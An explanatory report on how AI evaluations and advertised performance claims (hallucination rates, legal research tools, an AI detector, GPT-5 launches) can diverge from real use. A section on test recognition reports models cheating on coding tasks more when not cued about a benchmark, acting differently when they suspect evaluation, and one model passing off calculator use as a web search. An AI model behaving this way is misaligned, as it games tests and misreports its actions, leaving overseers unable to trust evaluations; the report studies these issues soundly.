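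A simulated user like this would be a poor choice for a flattery test. It would push the model hardest when the model was wrong, and it might lead a model that had just given in to a false belief back to the right answer. FIGS gives its simulated user a plan for each message, which may prevent the problem, but Huang didn't test that.

The result depends partly on the definition of pushback. After the chatbot disagreed, 21.2% of Luna's messages restated the request with phrases such as "I meant". If all of these count as pushback, the difference between Luna and real users disappears. Huang had another model read 40 of the messages and estimates that about half were a way of insisting. If only those count, the difference shrinks but remains. The Claude results are also less certain because they come from only about 200 conversations.

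Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's but didn't make it respond more to disagreement. Luna did better when told to use only the knowledge the user had shown. It corrected its own character less often but still disputed about half of the chatbot's objections that the judge considered wrong. Test makers can't assume that a more detailed prompt will produce a realistic person.

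*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks, drawn from customer service and similar work. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, so a developer who relied on their ratings would think customers were happier than they are. More capable models didn't necessarily simulate users more realistically.

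Simulated users can make a chatbot look either worse or better than it does with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) had people in the US work with AI agents on tasks that simulated users had already tried. On the hardest tasks, where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded with real people 30.8% of the time. On moderately difficult tasks, where agents succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, the rate with real people was 39.0%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so an accurate average wouldn't prove that the simulation was accurate for any particular kind of task.

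Simulated users are still useful for finding failures. If a simulated student pressures a model into writing a whole essay, that shows the model can do this, even if the student is unrealistic. Estimating how often it happens in practice, or what students learn, requires real people.

### Measurement on real traffic

A company can look for problems in its own users' conversations. OpenAI did this when it counted major errors in GPT-5's replies in 2025 and when it forecast policy violations in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. These figures come closest to answering a user's question because they are rates, and common requests count more towards them than rare ones.

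Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most tests before release give limited evidence about how often a behaviour will occur in use. They instead use the new model to replay recent conversations, which is the method behind the GPT-5.6 forecast. OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in GPT-5.4 before the model's release. Across several models, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. When a behaviour became much more or less common after a release, the replays predicted the change better than OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.

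Replays can also expose problems that nobody thought to test for. In one case, a model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search, which someone writing an honesty test would be unlikely to anticipate. OpenAI reports that its automated search of replayed conversations would have caught this "calculator hacking" before release.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a billion people each sent one message a day, a behaviour at that threshold would occur 5,000 times a day. Each replay also covers only one new reply, so it can't show whether a user becomes more dependent or misinformed over several exchanges. The traffic doesn't show what happened after the chat ended, which is when many participants in the medical experiment went wrong.

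Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the conversations are private. OpenAI removes identifying details and leaves out conversations from people who don't let it use their data, possibly including those who worry most about privacy. The company also decides which behaviours to count, how to label them and which results to publish. Full Fact can put its own questions to the same chatbots every day, but it can't find out how often other people ask those questions.

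An outside group could instead work inside the company. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), the research organisation Transluce said its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. It plans to share its findings with OpenAI and the public. The review could reveal whether the tests are sound, but readers would still have to trust Transluce's account of material they can't see.

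### When a model recognizes a test

A test can closely resemble ordinary use and still mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute raised this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This alignment evaluation checked whether the model behaved as its developers intended.

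The 96% doesn't mean that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved better as a result. It also doesn't show how often the model would wonder the same thing about a request for a recipe. OpenAI has compared how often an older model, GPT-5.2, labelled different kinds of conversation as tests. The model gave that label to 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and almost 100% of traditional evaluations, which were mostly made up of artificial examples. Replayed conversations therefore seem to avoid much of the problem, while invented scenarios may not.

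The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning or restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved the results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. The models may have done worse in the tests because they misunderstood what the testers wanted.

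In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment that points in the more worrying direction. In coding tasks that gave models an obvious chance to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line about a benchmark that measures how agents behave. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

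Companies have published more about how often models suspect a test than about how much that suspicion changes their behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use internally, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. In 43% of its audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this percentage doesn't show whether the choices were better or worse, or by how much.

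For everyday tests, the risk depends on what the test measures. A model that recognizes a trivia question as part of a benchmark still has to produce the right answer, although it might guess more or less often. Recognition could matter more in tests of flattery, manipulation or privacy, because a model can often behave well just by identifying the behaviour the testers want. If a user reveals a secret and then asks for an email to their manager, for example, the model may easily recognize a privacy test.

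A tester can look for this effect by running the same scenario with and without details that reveal it is a test, such as an invented company name or a convenient secret. If the leak rate barely changes, recognizing the test is less likely to explain a good score. Comparing results directly with real use is harder because it requires access to private conversations. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use for its own agents.

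## Where do public claims go further than the evidence?

Most people learn about test results from an advertisement, a launch post or a headline, which has room for one number but rarely for the test conditions. Those conditions can change what the number means. Companies often give them in system cards, and researchers give them in papers, but companies, critics, journalists and regulators leave them out when they quote the number.

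### How to check a claim

Suppose a company announces that its new chatbot "hallucinates 50% less". A reader can check this in six steps:

1. Find the test. If the company doesn't identify one, nobody can check the claim.
2. Look at the items. They may be everyday requests, exam questions or cases that an older model got wrong.
3. Find the denominator. The 50% could refer to individual claims, to whole replies, or only to questions the model failed to answer correctly.
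4. Check the settings, especially web search and reasoning effort, which is how much computing the model does before it replies.
5. Identify the comparison, which could be the company's previous model, an older one or a competitor's.
6. Find out who chose the questions and who graded the answers.

The reader can then write the strongest sentence that fits all six answers. An example is "In the company's own test of 300 difficult legal questions, with web search on, 6% of the new model's claims were wrong, compared with 12% for last year's model." Giving both rates matters because a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% is also a 50% reduction but would make much less difference to a user.

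The choice of questions alone can produce a 50% reduction in errors. Suppose an old and a new model each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and both miss 50 of the same questions. The models are equally accurate on the full set, but if a tester keeps only the 100 questions that the old model got wrong, the new model makes 50 errors and the old model makes 100.

Whether an error rate covers all questions or only those attempted can matter just as much. OpenAI's article on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. A company could truthfully advertise that the newer model makes 65% fewer errors, even though it is also slightly less accurate. Among the questions each model attempted,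 the error rate fell from 76% to 54%, a reduction of less than 30%.

Test settings can differ even within one system card. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at its highest reasoning setting and safety tests at its lowest, because the lowest is closer to how most people use the model. A user may therefore never get both the reported capability and the reported safety at the same setting.

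### "Hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell lawyers access to databases of court decisions and legislation. Both have added chatbots that search these databases before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw, its database.

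*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions. The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, registered the questions publicly in advance, so they couldn't later select the ones the tools got wrong. Some questions came from bar exam preparation, and others concerned disagreements between courts or recent changes in the law. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

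| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate, but a lawyer would have much more reason to trust an answer from Lexis+ AI. If we leave out incomplete answers (refusals and correct answers without proper citations), about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's remaining answers were hallucinated, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which probably raised its hallucination rate.

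In its advertisement, LexisNexis promises only that the linked citations are real, which is a narrower claim than it sounds. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on vehicle searches as current law and linked to the case that had overturned it. The case exists, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in that sense, but the answer was wrong. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet the same standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. They also mention a report that Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025 in 2024. If the report is accurate, even the narrow claim was false.

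One wrong answer disproves a claim that a tool never hallucinates, so the questions didn't have to represent everything lawyers ask. A claim that legal AI is wrong up to a third of the time would need representative questions, and the researchers explicitly reject using their results that way. They also found that the tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but they gave GPT-4 no legal database to search and told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

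### One severe error per 100,000

Pieces Technologies makes software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the state alleged these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty under the 2024 settlement, but it agreed to explain its performance figures and the possible harms of its products more clearly.

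The Texas Attorney General also made claims of different strengths in the same press release, first that an investigation found Pieces "made deceptive claims", and later only that the figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces complained that the release misrepresented the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's account includes no competing error rate from the state, so it doesn't show how often the software actually made severe errors.

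Supporting such a low rate requires checking a very large number of summaries. If severe errors occurred in 1 of every 100,000 summaries, a reviewer who read 100,000 would still have a 37% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate was lower, Pieces would have needed a random sample of about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors, because 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, enough to draw such a sample, but reviewers would have had to check it against patients' records and agree on what makes an error severe.

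### An AI detector with 98.3% accuracy

Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the tool's training material included blog posts and Wikipedia. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado in 2025.

Workado's 98.3% accuracy figure came from a test on academic writing, according to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado promoted its AI detector for marketing copy and other everyday writing but never tested it on them. The students had tested their model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%,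 and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC then overstated its case. Its press release gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". But accuracy also depends on how well a tool recognises human writing. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly recognised 95.8% of the human ones (2 × 74.5 − 53.2). It would then mislabel about 4% of human texts as AI-written, compared with half for a coin toss, a difference that matters a great deal to a student suspected of cheating. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) correctly applied the 53% only to AI-written text.

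### Three launch announcements

In the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported "significant advances in reducing hallucinations". *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), a press article on the launch, reports that GPT-5 made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. That is a fall of 3.3 percentage points, or 26%. The article also reports that 44% fewer replies contained a major factual error. All these figures can be correct, but a reader who sees only the 26% or the 44% could think the improvement much larger than a reader who sees only the 3.3 points.

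The article's comparison is probably about gpt-5-main, since OpenAI lists that version as GPT-4o's successor. The thinking mode had a much lower error rate, 4.5%, in OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, so the name "GPT-5" doesn't specify what a user gets.

For GPT-5.2, Aigazine reported a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30 to 40%, based on OpenAI's system card. The test used prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the answers. The size of the drop depends on the unit and on which older model a writer chooses:

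| Thinking version | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A company could honestly advertise any of four error reductions for GPT-5.2, depending on which earlier model it uses for comparison and whether it counts replies or individual claims. GPT-5.2 gave 34% fewer replies with a major error than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5. For individual claims, the reductions are 47% and 27%.

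GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI announced "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on especially challenging conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The announcement is fairly careful, since it names the comparison model, describes the prompts and states that the evaluations were internal.

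OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the test conditions that the launch text leaves out. OpenAI chose prompts on which the model was most likely to hallucinate, and an AI model with web access looked for the errors. As with its other tests of this kind, OpenAI warns against reading the results as everyday error rates. The flagged conversations came from users of earlier models, so results on them may exaggerate the improvement, as in the example of the two equally accurate models. The launch text also doesn't give the error rates before and after. A user can conclude that the new model did much better on difficult questions, but not that half of the errors in their own chats will disappear.

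### When critics and journalists overstate

The press article on GPT-5 also concluded from the 9.6% that "roughly one in 10 responses" could contain hallucinations. But the 9.6% is a share of claims, and the share of responses with at least one error is usually higher. The mistake probably made GPT-5 look better than it was.

A very high number can also make a chatbot seem worse than it is. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 86%. On Substack, karozieminski points out that this doesn't mean 86% of its answers were wrong. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43%, or about 37% of all the questions.

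Headlines about audits can also be too general. The EBU's audit covered only selected questions about the news, but one headline about it was "Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error." A person who asks for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet can't learn much from that figure. The headline also used "error" to include problems such as poor sourcing.

The results of persuasion experiments are also easy to exaggerate. The average shift of 9.4 points in the *Science* experiments came from paid participants talking with models told to persuade them. Combining that shift with ChatGPT's billion users wouldn't show that chatbots are manipulating whole electorates, because estimating the effect on an electorate requires knowing how many voters have such conversations. If 2% of voters each had one, the average shift across all voters would be about 0.2 points on the 100-point scale, before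 any of it faded. A shift alone isn't evidence of manipulation, though even a small one could matter in a close vote, and more people may have such conversations in future.

The table gives a corrected sentence for each case. The last claim is a hypothetical headline.

| Claim | Evidence behind it | Sentence the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research tools give hallucination-free citations | Sellers offered no test results, and researchers later graded answers to 202 hard questions | In 2024, three legal tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to 17–33% of 202 hard questions. |
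| Pieces makes fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 | The company's own metric, which Texas disputed | Pieces reports this rate by its own definition, and Texas alleged that it was likely inaccurate. |
| Workado's detector is 98.3% accurate | A test on academic text | The underlying model was 98.3% accurate on academic text and at best 74.5% on other text. |
| Workado's detector is only 53% accurate | The share of AI-written texts it caught | Outside academic writing, the model caught 53% of AI-written texts. |
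| GPT-5 has made significant advances in reducing hallucinations | OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o | In OpenAI's test, 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. |
| GPT-5.2 hallucinates 30–40% less | OpenAI's test on prompts like those in ChatGPT | A major error appeared in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's replies, 8.8% of GPT-5.1's and 7.3% of GPT-5's. |
| GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims | OpenAI's test on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts | On prompts chosen to be difficult, OpenAI found 52.5% fewer false claims than with GPT-5.3 Instant. |
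| One in ten GPT-5 replies could contain hallucinations | A share of claims, not replies | About one in ten of the claims OpenAI checked was incorrect. |
| GPT-5.5 hallucinates 86% of the time | The share of wrong answers among questions it failed to answer correctly | GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of a set of difficult questions. |
| Nearly half of AI answers contain an error | An audit of selected news questions | A fifth of the answers to these questions had a major accuracy error, and 45% had a significant problem of some kind. |
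| Chatbots are manipulating voters on a mass scale | Experiments with paid participants and models told to persuade | A short conversation with such a model moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, and much of the effect later faded. |

### What companies say in defence

When LexisNexis released a newer version of its tool, it defended its claim by pointing to the exact wording, writing that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". That is a fair account of the promise, but a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement is unlikely to think only of links. Magesh and colleagues found that even Thomson Reuters's executives used "hallucination" in different ways. One seemed to mean only invented cases and laws, while another meant any plausible but completely false response.

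Pieces maintained that it had described its accuracy correctly. It also told Fierce Healthcare that the industry lacks a system for classifying hallucinations by risk, and that it was developing one. A shared system would help, because a hospital can learn little from a rate of severe errors without knowing which errors count as severe. Until one exists, a company that advertises such a rate can publish its own definition of a severe error.

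OpenAI has a good statistical reason to use difficult prompts, which it says give a more sensitive signal of progress. If a new model halves the error rate from 20% to 10%, a tester needs about 200 replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it halves the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the tester needs about 4,700. Difficult prompts produce more errors, so testers can detect an improvement with far fewer replies. Even so, an announcement can give both error rates and say in the same sentence that the prompts were difficult.

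Journalists often shorten these claims further. In its headline about GPT-5.3 Instant, VentureBeat reported a 26.8% cut in hallucinations without specifying the kind of question. When a company puts the conditions in a separate document, many readers will probably see only the number.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

The FTC's final order against Workado bars the company from advertising how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. The order binds only Workado, which did not formally admit wrongdoing, but the ban on deceptive advertising applies much more widely. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing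 and will probably include information about how a company trained and tested its model.

Texas likewise acted without a new law on AI. In *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, the law firm Manatt treats the Pieces settlement as a reminder that states can use existing laws. States can act this way only after a company has advertised, and only if an official decides to investigate.

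In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to acknowledge what they leave out. That definition limits what they can claim from the results. The network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that the results hold under real-world conditions. But this requirement is in the code's safety and security chapter, which concerns severe risks from the most advanced models, so it does little to regulate ordinary advertisements about hallucinations.

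The guidance also has a large gap for anyone worried about flattery or manipulation, because it mainly covers tests of what a model can do and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out the interpretation of results and studies of how AI affects people's performance.

NIST, the US standards institute, has also drafted voluntary guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for comments on practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It invited responses from people who write test reports and from the business decision-makers and procurement specialists who read them. A later draft, which NIST announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers how to design assessments around an organisation's goals and an AI system's real-world effects.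 A hospital that followed this approach could test for the mistakes that would harm its patients, instead of relying on a general hallucination rate from the seller.
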